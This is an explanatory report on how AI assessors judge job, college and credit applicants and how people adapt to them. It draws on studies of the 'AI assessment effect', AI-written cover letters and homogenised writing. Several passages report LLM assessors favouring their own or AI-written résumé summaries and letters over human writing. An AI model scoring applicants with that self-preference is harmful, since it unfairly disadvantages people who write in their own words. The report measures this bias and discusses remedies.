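Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies are the best example of a global market that hasn't produced one standard. Large investors everywhere buy them, and the main raters cover many of the same companies. Yet *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters and found correlations between them of 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. The correlation between Moody's and S&P credit ratings was 0.92. If scores follow a bell curve, a company in one ESG rater's top tenth has about a 35% chance of being in another's at the average correlation, compared with about 72% at a correlation of 0.92.

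Berg and colleagues traced 56% of the disagreement to raters measuring the same thing in different ways. For example, one rater might judge a firm's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Another 38% came from raters covering different topics, and 6% from the weights they gave each topic. Agreeing on weights would therefore have removed little of the disagreement.

A likely reason credit raters agree more than ESG raters is that they are all trying to predict the same event, default, which everyone can observe. Nobody can observe whether a company is "responsible" in the same way, and being "a good employee" is closer to being responsible than to defaulting. This suggests that AI hiring assessors should disagree a good deal. They could still agree, however, because LLM developers train on much of the same text and use similar techniques, whereas ESG raters built their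 methods separately. Researchers could measure how much commercial hiring systems agree by sending the same applications through several of them in several countries.

A common standard could still spread even if AI assessments disagree. The global university rankings often differ, and the UK required a place in the top 50 of two out of three. A large employer could combine several AI scores in the same way.

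Differences in credit data are harder to overcome. Most lenders rely on records that banks and utilities report to a bureau in their own country, and people who emigrate usually leave those records behind. A model trained on American card payments is also of little use for assessing a Kenyan borrower whose history consists of mobile-money transfers. Scoring companies sell their methods worldwide, but they have to fit the formula to local records in each country, so the same borrower can have a good score in one country and none in another.

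The divide between Chinese and Western AI doesn't fully prevent employers in different countries from using the same models. Employers in mainland China mostly use Chinese models, because the leading American developers don't offer theirs there and China requires developers to register public chatbots with the government. But Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish models that anyone can download, so a vendor in Europe or Africa can build a hiring product on one.

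Laws on personal data have a similar weakness. The EU and China both restrict the transfer of personal data abroad, which makes it harder for a multinational to keep one worldwide pool of applicants. But a vendor can often comply by running a copy of the same model in each region, so the same model still assesses applicants in every country. Rules about the assessment itself, such as the EU AI Act's requirements for hiring and credit systems, could do more to split the market, unless vendors build one product for the strictest regulator and sell it everywhere.

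Governments may also resist depending on foreign AI assessors. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) urges developing countries to adapt AI to their own languages, institutions and data, and to avoid becoming more dependent on any single supplier. This advice is about AI in general, not hiring or lending in particular. Following it requires local data and skilled staff, which the poorest countries have least of, so they seem the most likely to import an assessor unchanged.

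### How far each field has gone

Credit scoring comes closest to a standard within countries, but few assessments vary more between them. In the United States it has gone through every stage that bond ratings did, including being written into government rules. The Federal Housing Administration, for example, insures mortgages with a deposit as low as 3.5% only for borrowers who score at least 580, or who have no score but can show in some other way that they pay their bills. Germany and China have their own bureaus and scales. AI will probably spread in credit scoring as a method, with lenders in many countries using similar models on separate data.

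Universities have hardly begun to use AI to judge whole applications, and there is no sign of a common AI standard for essays or application files. English tests are an exception. A computer does most of the scoring for Pearson's PTE Academic, which puts speaking, writing, reading and listening on a single scale from 10 to 90. Universities in many countries accept it, and the Australian and British governments accept versions of it for visas. Some rival tests use human examiners, so applicants who distrust the computer can usually take one of those instead. Still, PTE Academic shows that institutions in different countries can accept the same automated assessment and write it into their rules. It helped that the test measures one fairly well-defined skill, and that universities already wanted a cheap way to compare applicants from different school systems.

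Hiring lies between the two. Large employers and vendors have brought the same tools to many countries, but applicants have no common score to take from one employer to the next, and governments have been more inclined to restrict AI hiring tools than to require them. Most small employers still don't use AI to screen anyone, and at small local firms the owner will probably go on assessing applicants. A worldwide standard is therefore most plausible for the entry-level and graduate jobs that multinationals fill in bulk, where a few vendors could eventually assess a large share of applicants.

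## How people and firms behave when a machine judges them

Applicants rarely know what an AI assessor rewards, so they have to guess. To study these guesses, researchers have given two groups the same task and varied only who they said would judge it.

### The AI assessment effect

People who expect an AI to judge them describe themselves as more analytical, and less guided by intuition and emotion, than people who expect a human judge. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports this "AI assessment effect" across twelve studies with 13,342 participants.

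Goergen and colleagues asked 513 people to imagine applying to a fictitious college that would assess how they approached an unspecified task. Half were told that the assessor was an AI, and half that it was a person. On a seven-point scale, people who expected the AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). Each gap is a little over 0.4 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI group rated their approach as more analytical than about two-thirds of those who expected a person did. Four replications by the same team found gaps of 0.22 to 0.72 standard deviations.

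The gap was 0.30 in a sample of 1,166 Americans recruited to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. It was larger among younger people. Knowing more about AI or using it more often made no detectable difference, so the effect doesn't seem to come mainly from people unfamiliar with AI.

All these people were describing how they would approach an imaginary task, and had nothing to gain. Goergen and colleagues therefore had 1,789 others apply for a place in an exclusive pool of research participants. Applicants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least like themselves. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they all come first and 26 if they all come last. The median total was 16 for applicants who expected an algorithm to judge the ranking and 18 for those who expected a person, a difference equal to moving one analytical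 attribute up two places. Applicants who expected an algorithm therefore still presented themselves as more analytical, but the effect was fairly small, at roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Three later studies with the same task found gaps of about 0.1 to 0.3.

Evidence from real job applications is weaker. The team advertised the same event-planning job twice on the freelancing site Upwork, once with an AI assessor and once with a human one. The 278 freelancers in the final sample rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), averaging 4.41 for the AI-assessed job and 4.02 for the human-assessed one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 24. Freelancers also chose whether to apply, so the two adverts may have attracted different people.

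Applicants guess who or what is assessing them even when nobody tells them. Equalture, which sells game-based hiring tests, hadn't told its applicants how it assessed them, but in a survey of 1,421 of them, the typical applicant suspected that an algorithm did most of the assessing. Those who suspected this more strongly also reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion explained little of the variation in how much applicants said they adjusted.

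Many employers tell applicants that AI helps with the early stages but a person makes the final decision. People who read a notice like this presented themselves as more analytical than those who expected only a human to assess them, but less analytical than those who expected only an AI to do so.

### Testing the belief behind the effect

Goergen and colleagues think the effect comes from a common belief that AI values analysis over intuition. In the college study, participants' agreement that their assessor valued analysis over intuition averaged 5.79 out of 7 for the AI and 4.19 for the human. In a statistical analysis, this belief accounted for about 0.30 of the 0.41-point gap in analytical self-description. But people who hold the belief may also differ in other ways that affect how they describe themselves, so the analysis can't establish that the belief is the cause.

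Two more experiments tried to change the belief. In the first, some people who expected an algorithm had to write down why they might be wrong about what it was good at judging. Their median total on the ranking task was 20, the same as for people who expected a human. The median was 18 for people who expected an algorithm and didn't get this prompt. In the second, the instructions called it a "misjudgment" to think that algorithms can't process emotions and intuition, and asked people for a reason an algorithm might focus on them. These people presented themselves as even less analytical than people who expected a human did.

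The second prompt was close to a hint about which answer would score well, and some people may have followed it without changing their minds about AI in general. Still, people were told in both cases that an algorithm would assess them, and they changed their answers when they changed their idea of what it would favor. This is much stronger evidence for the belief than the statistical analysis.

People were trying to game the assessment by presenting themselves as more analytical without becoming better at analysis. This would work only if the AI really did rate analytical people higher. Goergen and colleagues warn that it may not, since AI models are becoming better at detecting and interpreting emotion. An applicant for a nursing job who plays down empathy because an AI will read the form might be hiding the quality the employer told the AI to look for.

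### How selection could change

To estimate how adapting to an AI assessor could affect selection, Goergen and colleagues had 1,138 people describe themselves twice, at least four days apart, and changed the assessor for some of them. One group expected no assessment the first time and averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale. People who expected a human assessor averaged 5.60, and those who expected an AI averaged 5.85. People adapt to human assessors too, but in this study the shift from the unassessed average was more than twice as large when they expected an AI.

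Goergen and colleagues then supposed that an employer wants people who score above 6. At that threshold, 27% of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them. Other thresholds gave similar patterns.

This figure is a poor forecast of how many hiring decisions would change. Most people's scores are close to 6, so a small change in how they describe themselves can take them over the threshold. Some would also cross it between any two surveys, even with the same assessor. If an employer ranks applicants and hires the top fifty, the selection changes only when some people adapt more than others. The employer then favours those who adapt most in the direction it rewards, and they may not be the most analytical people.

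### Companies that write for machines

Companies have had longer than job applicants to adapt to being read by software. American public companies file annual and quarterly reports with the SEC, and investors increasingly use software to read them. Automated downloads of these reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

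Software can judge the tone of a report simply by counting negative words. General-purpose word lists do this badly for company reports because they count routine accounting words such as "tax" and "liability" as negative. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list designed for financial documents. It helped investors read reports, but companies could also learn from it which words the software was likely to count against them.

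Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, used the publication of this list to test whether companies were writing for machines. They compared companies with many machine readers to companies with few, before and after 2011:

effect of machine readers = change in negative tone at companies with many − change at companies with few

After 2011, companies with many machine readers reduced their measured negative tone more than other companies did. Subtracting the other companies' change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as an economic recovery. Cao and colleagues estimated machine readership from automated downloads and from how many of a company's shares AI-equipped investors held. They also used a second date, the 2018 release of BERT, a language model that processes each word in the context of the words around it.

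Companies adapted most if they had the most to gain, such as those that needed to raise money, or the least to lose, such as those at low risk of being sued. The economists' model of gaming predicts this. Some companies may also have changed how their managers spoke. Where machine readership was high, audio software rated managers' speech as more positive and excited.

Companies also made their reports easier for software to process, which helps investors modestly. But avoiding the listed words is gaming if the business is no healthier than before. These companies had to guess much less than job applicants, because anyone could look up the list. In a summary of the study, Cao and colleagues warn that this kind of feedback could lead to manipulation and collusion as well as better communication.

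### When AI makes a good letter cheap

Applicants can now use AI to write their applications. This affects what an assessor, human or machine, can learn from an application, even an honest one. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that an otherwise useless activity can reveal ability if it costs able people less. Suppose a cover letter written for a particular job adds $2 to an applicant's expected earnings. Writing it costs a strong programmer $1 of time and a weak one, who takes longer to understand the job, $3. Only strong programmers will write such letters, so an employer who receives one knows the applicant is strong. If an AI tool cuts the cost to ten cents for everyone, weak programmers will send them too, and the employer can no longer use the letters to tell strong applicants from weak ones.

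In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert looked for this change on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short online jobs. Each applicant names a price and writes a short cover letter. Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 applications within minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable to them. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. Galdin and Silbert had an LLM score the letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how well they responded to the particular job.

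Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better than another raised an applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting their price by $26. Among people who got the job, each extra three points on the letter went with about a five-percentage-point higher chance of finishing it with a five-star rating. Much of this link came from effort, because people who spent longer on an application usually wrote a better letter and went on to do better work. Even so, applicants spent an average of only under a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the letter.

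In April 2023 Freelancer.com added a tool that writes a letter with one click. By spring 2024 a letter one standard deviation better was worth only about $15, and the letter's score no longer predicted whether the work would go well. The later sample of completed jobs is much smaller, but large enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one. The time people spent applying still predicted good work, but employers couldn't see that time and could no longer infer it from the letter. Among letters written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower.

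Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same tool with different methods in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. They measured how closely the wording of each letter matched the job post in 5.8 million applications for programming and marketing jobs from January to September 2023. Only people on the more expensive membership plans could use the tool, so the researchers compared them with everyone else before and after its launch. Using the tool raised the match by 1.31 standard deviations, and people who had written the least tailored letters gained most from access to it.

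After the launch, the link between a well-matched letter and a callback, meaning a private chat with the employer, weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. Employers who had hired on the site before reacted more strongly than newcomers did. The link with callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for other letters. Some of those other letters may have been written with ChatGPT, but people who still wrote their own probably also lost some of the benefit of a well-matched letter.

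Most of this adaptation was more like gaming than improvement. Over three-quarters of the letters written with the tool went out within a minute of the click, which leaves little time to think about the job. The gaming wasn't very successful either. Access to the tool seemed to raise the chance of a callback by about 5%, but Cui and colleagues don't consider that result robust. *Labor market signals* (2026) similarly found in two field experiments that LLMs improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but brought no more invitations to interview, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that matter less to recruiters.

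AI help can also make applications more informative. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk*, describe the quality of an application as

quality = effort + expertise + gain from AI + noise

AI makes expertise harder to judge when it helps non-experts somewhat more than experts, because the two groups' applications then look more alike. It can make expertise easier to judge when experts gain much more. If everyone gained the same amount, evaluators could allow for it. In experiments with job applicants and entrepreneurs, access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors in judging expertise by 4% to 9% on average. But evaluators became more accurate about people from non-English-speaking countries, because the experts among them gained much more than the non-experts. One likely reason is that ChatGPT helped these experts express what they already knew. It would be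 odd to call that gaming, although it raised their scores without making them more expert.

### Who gains and loses jobs

Galdin and Silbert modelled the site as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if letters revealed nothing. In the simulation, employers hired people in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Able people tended to need higher pay, so they lost out when employers had little to compare except price. The largest loss, 24%, fell on people who were both very able and expensive. Employers were no worse off overall, because lower wages made up for less able workers.

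These changes are simulated. The model infers ability from the prices people asked and the effort they put into applications, rather than measuring it directly. The simulation also removes all the information in letters, but real employers still gave better letters some weight in 2024, so the actual changes in hiring were probably smaller, at least up to 2024.

In the first five months, Cui and colleagues found no clear change in wages on the site or in the share of jobs that employers filled or workers completed. This doesn't settle whether less able people got the jobs, because the totals can stay the same while different people are hired. Five months may also have been too short to see the full effect. Employers did, however, clearly rely more on work history, and the link between an applicant's reputation score on the site and callbacks grew by 22%. Galdin and Silbert found a similar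 shift over a longer period. In their figures, employers valued a one standard deviation better reputation as much as a price cut of about $28 at first and about $46 later.

That shift helps people with a track record and makes it harder for newcomers to build one. Freelancer.com shows every employer an applicant's past ratings. Employers choosing among school leavers have no such ratings, so the loss of useful cover letters could do more harm there.

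The employers in these studies were people, and they began to discount tailored letters within a month of the tool's launch. An AI assessor that scores letters in a fixed way will keep giving tailored letters high scores until someone changes it. For example, the LLM that Galdin and Silbert used gave an average of 5.2 to letters from before ChatGPT and 11.9 to those written with the site's tool. An employer that hired by this score would have strongly favoured applicants who had the tool write their letters, even without any self-preference (an AI model's tendency to rate its own writing above other people's).

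### When people guess wrong

The freelancers who used the tool produced what employers had previously rewarded, but people can also adapt in ways that lower their score with the assessor they have in mind. For *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) recruited 208 people in the United States to write captions for 20 photographs. About half expected ChatGPT to grade the captions, and the others expected a graduate student. In both groups, a caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30% for its photograph, so people had no reason to care how strict their grader was.

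People who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions wrote longer ones, averaging 251 characters compared with 229 for people who expected a human. They also pasted text into 20% of their captions, compared with 10% in the other group, which suggests they got more help from AI or other tools. Almog and colleagues then had both ChatGPT and three graduate students grade every caption. ChatGPT gave an average of 6.05 out of 9 to captions written for it and 6.32 to those written for a human.

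Both the human graders and ChatGPT gave higher grades to longer captions. An extra 100 characters added about one point to the human grade and half a point to ChatGPT's. People still wrote shorter captions for the human, and Almog and colleagues suspect they did so because they mistakenly expected a human to prefer something concise. Among captions of equal length, those written for ChatGPT were somewhat worse by either grader's standard.

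People may also have cared less about doing well, since they said they would be less happy about a high score from ChatGPT than from a human. The experiment can't separate this cause from a mistaken guess, and its 208 participants were writing captions rather than applying for jobs. But it does show that people can respond to an AI assessor in a way that lowers the grade it gives them.

The companies that avoided negative words could check their reports against a published list. Most job applicants have only a general idea of what computers are like, and they can't tell from a rejection whether that idea was wrong. They may keep playing down their intuition and empathy for years, even if employers switch to models that reward both. Employers would then see many applicants who seem analytical, and might never realise that their own notices about AI assessment were part of the reason.

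## Whether applicants come to write alike, and who pays for it

Applicants may not need to guess what an AI assessor rewards if they have the same model write their application. Many LLMs show self-preference, rating their own text above equivalent text by people or other models. If employers rely on a few LLMs, applicants have a reason to write with the same ones, and their applications could become more alike. People who already write like an LLM would lose little, but others would have to pay for help or give up their own way of writing.

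### Self-preference in hiring

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that jobseekers had written before LLMs came into wide use. They cut the opening summary from each and had nine LLMs write replacements based on the rest of the résumé. Each LLM then saw its own summary next to the original and picked the stronger one. Both summaries described the same person with the same career. Xu and colleagues defined

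self-preference = chance of picking its own text − chance of picking the other text

After adjustment for quality, the gap was 67 to 82 percentage points for the larger models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had the largest gap, which means it would pick its own summary about 91 times in 100. Smaller models had much smaller gaps, and the smallest had none.

The adjustment matters because an LLM may write better summaries than most jobseekers. Xu and colleagues compared the two summaries in each pair using a regression that allowed for differences in length, vocabulary, tone and grammar, and in how closely each matched the rest of the résumé. It couldn't allow for anything they didn't measure, such as whether a summary picked out the facts an employer would care about, so they also paid 18 people to choose the better summary without knowing who had written it. The three LLMs in this test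 consistently chose their own summaries, even where people preferred the jobseeker's. This check is more convincing than the regression, but it was small, with three people judging 30 pairs for each comparison.

A forced choice exaggerates small preferences, so a gap of 82 points does not necessarily show a large bias. When two summaries describe the same person, they differ only in style, and a slight preference for one style can decide nearly every pair. Real applicants also differ in what they have done, and those differences may outweigh a slight preference for style.

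Xu and colleagues' simulation of a shortlist has some of the same weakness. They entered five candidates twice, once with the jobseeker's summary and once with a summary written by the LLM doing the assessing, and had that LLM pick four of the ten entries. Without bias, it would have picked two of each kind on average. Across 24 occupations, the entries with the LLM's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture. But each candidate competed against a copy with the same career, so style mattered more than it would among applicants with different careers.

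LLMs preferred their own text to another LLM's much less consistently than to human text. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12 to 16 points, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own. None of the three models showed a statistically significant preference for its own text over the others' when people's judgments were the standard of quality. Xu and colleagues therefore found mainly a preference for AI text over human text, and an applicant could benefit from it without knowing which model the employer uses.

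### Whether newer models do the same

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of the eleven scored all the letters from 1 to 10. When the assessors saw the résumé as well as the letter, the strongest self-preference was 0.22 points. Scores based on résumés alone averaged 2.25 points higher for well-matched candidates than for moderately matched ones. The 0.22 figure overstates that model's self-preference, because the nine assessors together also rated its letters 0.10 points above average.

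Recent models seem to favour their own writing only slightly once they have real information about the candidate. But Pagan and colleagues tested no letters written by people, so they could not show whether newer models still favour AI text over human text. That preference was the larger of the two in 2025.

The choice of writing tool still made some difference. The assessors gave lower scores to letters from two small models that run on a laptop. In the worst combination, where the well-matched candidates used one of these and the moderately matched ones used a stronger model, about two of every 25 well-matched candidates lost their place in the top half, and random variation in the scores displaced about two more. Pagan and colleagues use the laptop models to represent applicants who can't pay for AI. Most such applicants would probably use a free chatbot instead, so the result is better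 evidence about the effect of a weak tool than about the effect of poverty.

The models assessing the letters largely rewarded the same features. Letters scored higher if they were easy to read and stayed close to the wording and content of the job advert. Measurable features like these explained nearly all of the difference in scores between writers, which suggests that the models apply similar criteria that any writer could learn to meet.

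Some assessors also react to style without any clear preference. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates and rewrote their résumés without changing the qualifications, by adding padding, turning bullet points into paragraphs, polishing the prose or scrambling the layout. Six small open models then changed which of two candidates they rated better in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, counting changes to or from a tie. Applicants can't learn to write for an assessor this inconsistent. Chen and Xiao didn't test the large commercial models.

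### Remedies and lock-in

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies for self-preference. The simpler one, telling the LLM to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, reduced it by 17% for DeepSeek-V3, 26% for GPT-4o and 62% for Llama 3.3. Having two small models with little self-preference vote alongside the large one reduced it by 60% to 71%, although Xu and colleagues give 63% as the largest reduction from either remedy.

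Much of the vote's reduction in bias could come from added randomness. If the two small models had chosen at random, they would have outvoted the large one a quarter of the time, and GPT-4o's 82-point gap would have fallen to 41. The actual vote reduced it to 30. Xu and colleagues measured only the bias, not whether the panel chose better summaries. Telling the model to ignore authorship takes almost no effort and carries less risk, but it left most of the bias in place in two of the three models.

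Xu and colleagues also warn of lock-in, in which an early advantage becomes permanent. Applicants who write in the favoured style get more interviews, others copy them, and employers come to expect the dominant LLM's style. The researchers didn't test this, and the newer results count against the idea that one model's style would win. GPT-4o-mini's letters were among the favourites when assessors saw only the letter, but slightly below average when they saw the résumé too. Also, few applicants know which model an employer uses, and developers replace their models often.

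Applicants seem more likely to get locked into a general AI style. If all the main assessors prefer that style to ordinary human writing, applicants have a reason to adopt it however often the models change. Once nearly everyone writes this way, the style no longer gives anyone an advantage, but an applicant who drops it is still at a disadvantage.

### More varied words, fewer ideas

College essays are a good place to check whether applicants are starting to write alike, because thousands of them answer the same questions. Moon, Green and Kushlev analysed 2,200 essays in *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, measuring how many new ideas each further essay added to a collection. Human essays added more than GPT-4's did, and the gap widened as the collection grew. Changing the model's instructions and settings didn't close the gap. A reader may find nothing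 wrong with a single AI essay, because the similarity shows only across many essays.

Real applicants mix AI text with their own. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, compared personal statements written before and after ChatGPT's release, by 372,793 applicants in all. The words became more varied while the ideas became more alike, both within essays and between them. The change was strongest among applicants from minority groups. Other changes over those years could have contributed, but AI use produced the same pattern in three controlled experiments.

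Both human and AI raters judged the later essays more creative, even when they considered many essays together, apparently because of the varied wording. An admissions office is therefore unlikely to notice the loss of ideas just by reading, and replacing its readers with an AI model wouldn't help.

Some evidence suggests that the missing ideas were not all bad ones. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each of several thousand human essays was from the ideas in essays that GPT-5-mini wrote for the same questions. The more distant essays scored higher for creativity. For each standard deviation of distance from the AI's ideas, the writer's entrance test score was on average 0.10 standard deviations higher, and their college grades were 0.05 standard deviations higher. These links are far too weak to help anyone choose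 between two applicants.

Using different models may not make applicants' writing much more varied. In a separate task, people listed unusual uses for a brick, and their ideas covered a wider range than those of 66 LLMs combined.

### Whose style becomes the standard

LLMs write more like some applicants than others. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) used programs trained to predict applicants' backgrounds from their essays to classify essays by several older LLMs. The programs attributed 74% to 90% of the AI essays to applicants with college-educated parents, though only about half of the real applicants had such parents. They attributed 60% to 95% to private-school students, who made up 15% of the real applicants. They also often predicted below-average grades, so the style isn't simply that of strong students.

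Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether AI help pulls writers in one country towards the style of another. They had 60 Indians and 58 Americans each write four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a public figure, one about a festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. While typing, 65 of the participants, chosen at random, saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words.

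The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from −1 to 1. Indians who used AI moved further towards unaided American writing (0.22 standard deviations) than Americans who used it moved towards unaided Indian writing (0.12). Grammar corrections don't explain the difference, since errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

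Some of the change was in content. Indians writing unaided about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those using AI wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The model always suggested Christmas first as a favourite festival.

The email is closer to a job application, and it contained few obvious cultural references. A program could tell Indian from American emails 83% of the time when people wrote unaided, but only 60% of the time when they had AI help. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the writers with AI help, so the program could detect little difference between the two groups. The result rests on one email per person, with no job at stake. A jobseeker with a chatbot can also ask for a different style, which users of automatic suggestions can't do.

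Both groups finished their texts faster with AI, but each accepted suggestion saved Indian writers less time than it saved Americans. Indian writers accepted 25% of the suggestions they saw, compared with 19% for Americans, and edited them more often.

### How LLM assessors treat other kinds of English

It is less clear whether LLM assessors give lower marks to people who write differently. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), a study of AI feedback on students' writing, cites earlier research that found LLMs favour standard academic English, which disadvantages multilingual students who use other varieties. All nine assessors in Pagan and colleagues' study scored assertive-sounding letters higher. That could hurt applicants who grew up where letters are expected to be modest, though AI wrote every letter in the study.

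Evidence from language tests doesn't show a general penalty for non-native writers. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes an earlier study by Liu, Qi and Lu, in which a version of GPT-3.5 marked 880 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The writers' first languages were Chinese, French, German and Spanish. The model marked all four groups more leniently than human markers did, and it was most lenient with German speakers. Its marks agreed with human marks closely enough to meet the test maker's standard only for Spanish speakers. Unequal leniency still matters when applicants compete, because a generous mark for one person can mean that another loses a place. However, some subgroups contained as few as four essays, and the model is now old.

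Assessors may also use software that claims to detect AI writing. Earlier research found that such detectors often mistook non-native writers' own work for AI text, but Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, found no sign of this in a current commercial detector. The detector flagged almost none of the essays that applicants to an American master's programme had written before ChatGPT, and it was no more likely to flag international applicants' essays than others.

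All of this concerns English. Xu and colleagues suspect that self-preference could do more harm in other languages, because LLMs are trained on less text in them, but they did not test any.

### When fitting in costs some people more

In 2019 Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan extended strategic classification to groups that pay different amounts to change their data. Suppose an employer wants to hire everyone with an ability of at least 60, but sees only a score that applicants can raise by polishing their applications. Passing is worth £300 to every applicant. Each extra point costs £15 for applicants with good support, such as coaching or fluent English, and £30 for everyone else. Applicants with good support will therefore pay for up to 20 extra points, and the rest for up to 10.

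| Pass mark | Lowest ability that passes with good support | Lowest ability that passes without it |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 60 |
| 75 | 55 | 65 |
| 80 | 60 | 70 |

If the pass mark is 70, people who aren't able enough get in because they have good support. If it is 80, able people without support are shut out, and at 75 some of both happens. Hu and colleagues showed that an assessor who has to use one rule for everyone will generally make both mistakes.

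In the same year, Smitha Milli and colleagues studied how much qualified people have to spend to pass. At a pass mark of 70, a person with an ability of 60 spends £150 with good support and £300 without it. At 80, these costs double to £300 and £600, and the person without support gives up. Milli and colleagues proved that whenever an assessor benefits from becoming stricter to guard against gaming, applicants who deserve to pass have to spend more.

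A free AI tool can make this better or worse. If it lowers the price to £15 a point for those without support and does nothing for the rest, a pass mark of 80 classifies everyone correctly, though many still have to pay for polish. If it halves the price for everyone, people with good support can add 40 points and the others 20, which doubles the gap between them. Hu and colleagues also found cases where a subsidy for the disadvantaged group left both groups worse off, because the assessor changed its rule in response.

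### The trade in advice

Wealthy families have long bought coaching for college essays, and companies sell jobseekers software that rewrites résumés. Xu and colleagues cite research by Emma Wiles and others in which algorithmic writing help improved jobseekers' résumés and led to more hires. In a later study by Wiles and John Horton, cited by Pagan and colleagues, jobseekers and employers both received AI tools. Applications increased, but the market got no better at matching people to jobs.

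Sellers of such help also gain when applicants think that machines read everything, whether or not they do. Where jobseekers overestimate how common AI screening is, as many in Switzerland did, sellers can market advice on pleasing AI assessors that may not exist.

In China much of the advice is now free. *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (Zhang, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, cites a forecast that AI application advisers will have over 92 million users in 2026. That is several times the number of students who take the gaokao, the national entrance exam, each year, so it presumably includes parents. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and the Ministry of Education all offer free advisers. Because exam marks largely decide admission, the tools help students choose universities and subjects rather than write essays. The ministry's tool uses past admissions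 data to recommend options based on a student's exam ranking and chosen subjects.

Such tools can help families who know little about universities, but they could also make students' course choices more alike. If thousands of students with similar marks receive similar advice, they may apply for the same courses and push up the marks needed to get in, which would make the advice wrong. Liu Dingding, an industry observer whom Zhang quotes, expects free AI to narrow the information gap while human consultants keep the market for personalised, premium advice.

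American applicants have a different problem, because colleges disagree about whether they may use AI at all. Anderson (2026) teaches writing to low-income applicants who would be the first in their families to attend college. In an opinion article, *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage*, Anderson describes students who study AI's prose style to avoid it. Some colleges encourage limited AI use, while the Common App, an application form shared by many colleges, treats AI-generated content as fraud. Anderson cites a College Board study that found private schools were more than twice as likely as public schools both to allow generative AI and to have a policy on it. Private school students are therefore more likely to have someone to tell them what is acceptable.

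### Whether free help narrows the gap

The best argument for free AI help is that it gives everyone something only some people could afford. Isley and colleagues found good evidence for part of this in 7,462 applications from 2020 to 2025 to the master's programme, which banned AI-written essays. By 2025, 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones had submitted at least one essay that was probably mostly AI-written. Essays improved after ChatGPT's release, mainly in grammar, style and clarity, and international applicants' essays improved most.

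An LLM scored the essays, so some of the rise in scores may reflect a bias towards AI text. But its scores agreed fairly well with those of admissions officers, and a count of grammatical errors is less open to such bias. Some of the hiring evidence is consistent with this, since ChatGPT helped evaluators recognise experts from non-English-speaking countries.

Better essays didn't bring better results, however. In 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7-point lower chance of admission. The gap shrank to 1.5 points after Isley and colleagues adjusted for about 400 other facts about the applicants and their earlier universities. Since these facts accounted for most of the gap, weaknesses the data don't capture may account for the rest. Still, in a separate test, admissions officers could often recognise AI writing, and they gave lower marks to essays they suspected were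 AI-written than to others of similar quality.

The penalty may be largest for low-income applicants, whom free AI help was supposed to benefit. Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, studied 81,663 applications to a selective American university. In 2024, the first full admissions cycle after ChatGPT's release, estimated AI use rose most among applicants who had received a fee waiver because of low income. Heavier use was also associated with a larger drop in predicted chance of admission for these applicants than for richer ones, even after Lee and colleagues controlled for grades, test scores and writing style.

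Lee and colleagues don't claim that AI use caused the fall. Applicants who were struggling for other reasons may have relied on it more. Earlier research that they cite suggests two other explanations: admissions readers may distrust polished writing that doesn't fit the rest of an application, and richer students may give AI more sophisticated instructions. In either case, the same free tool could help some students and hurt others.

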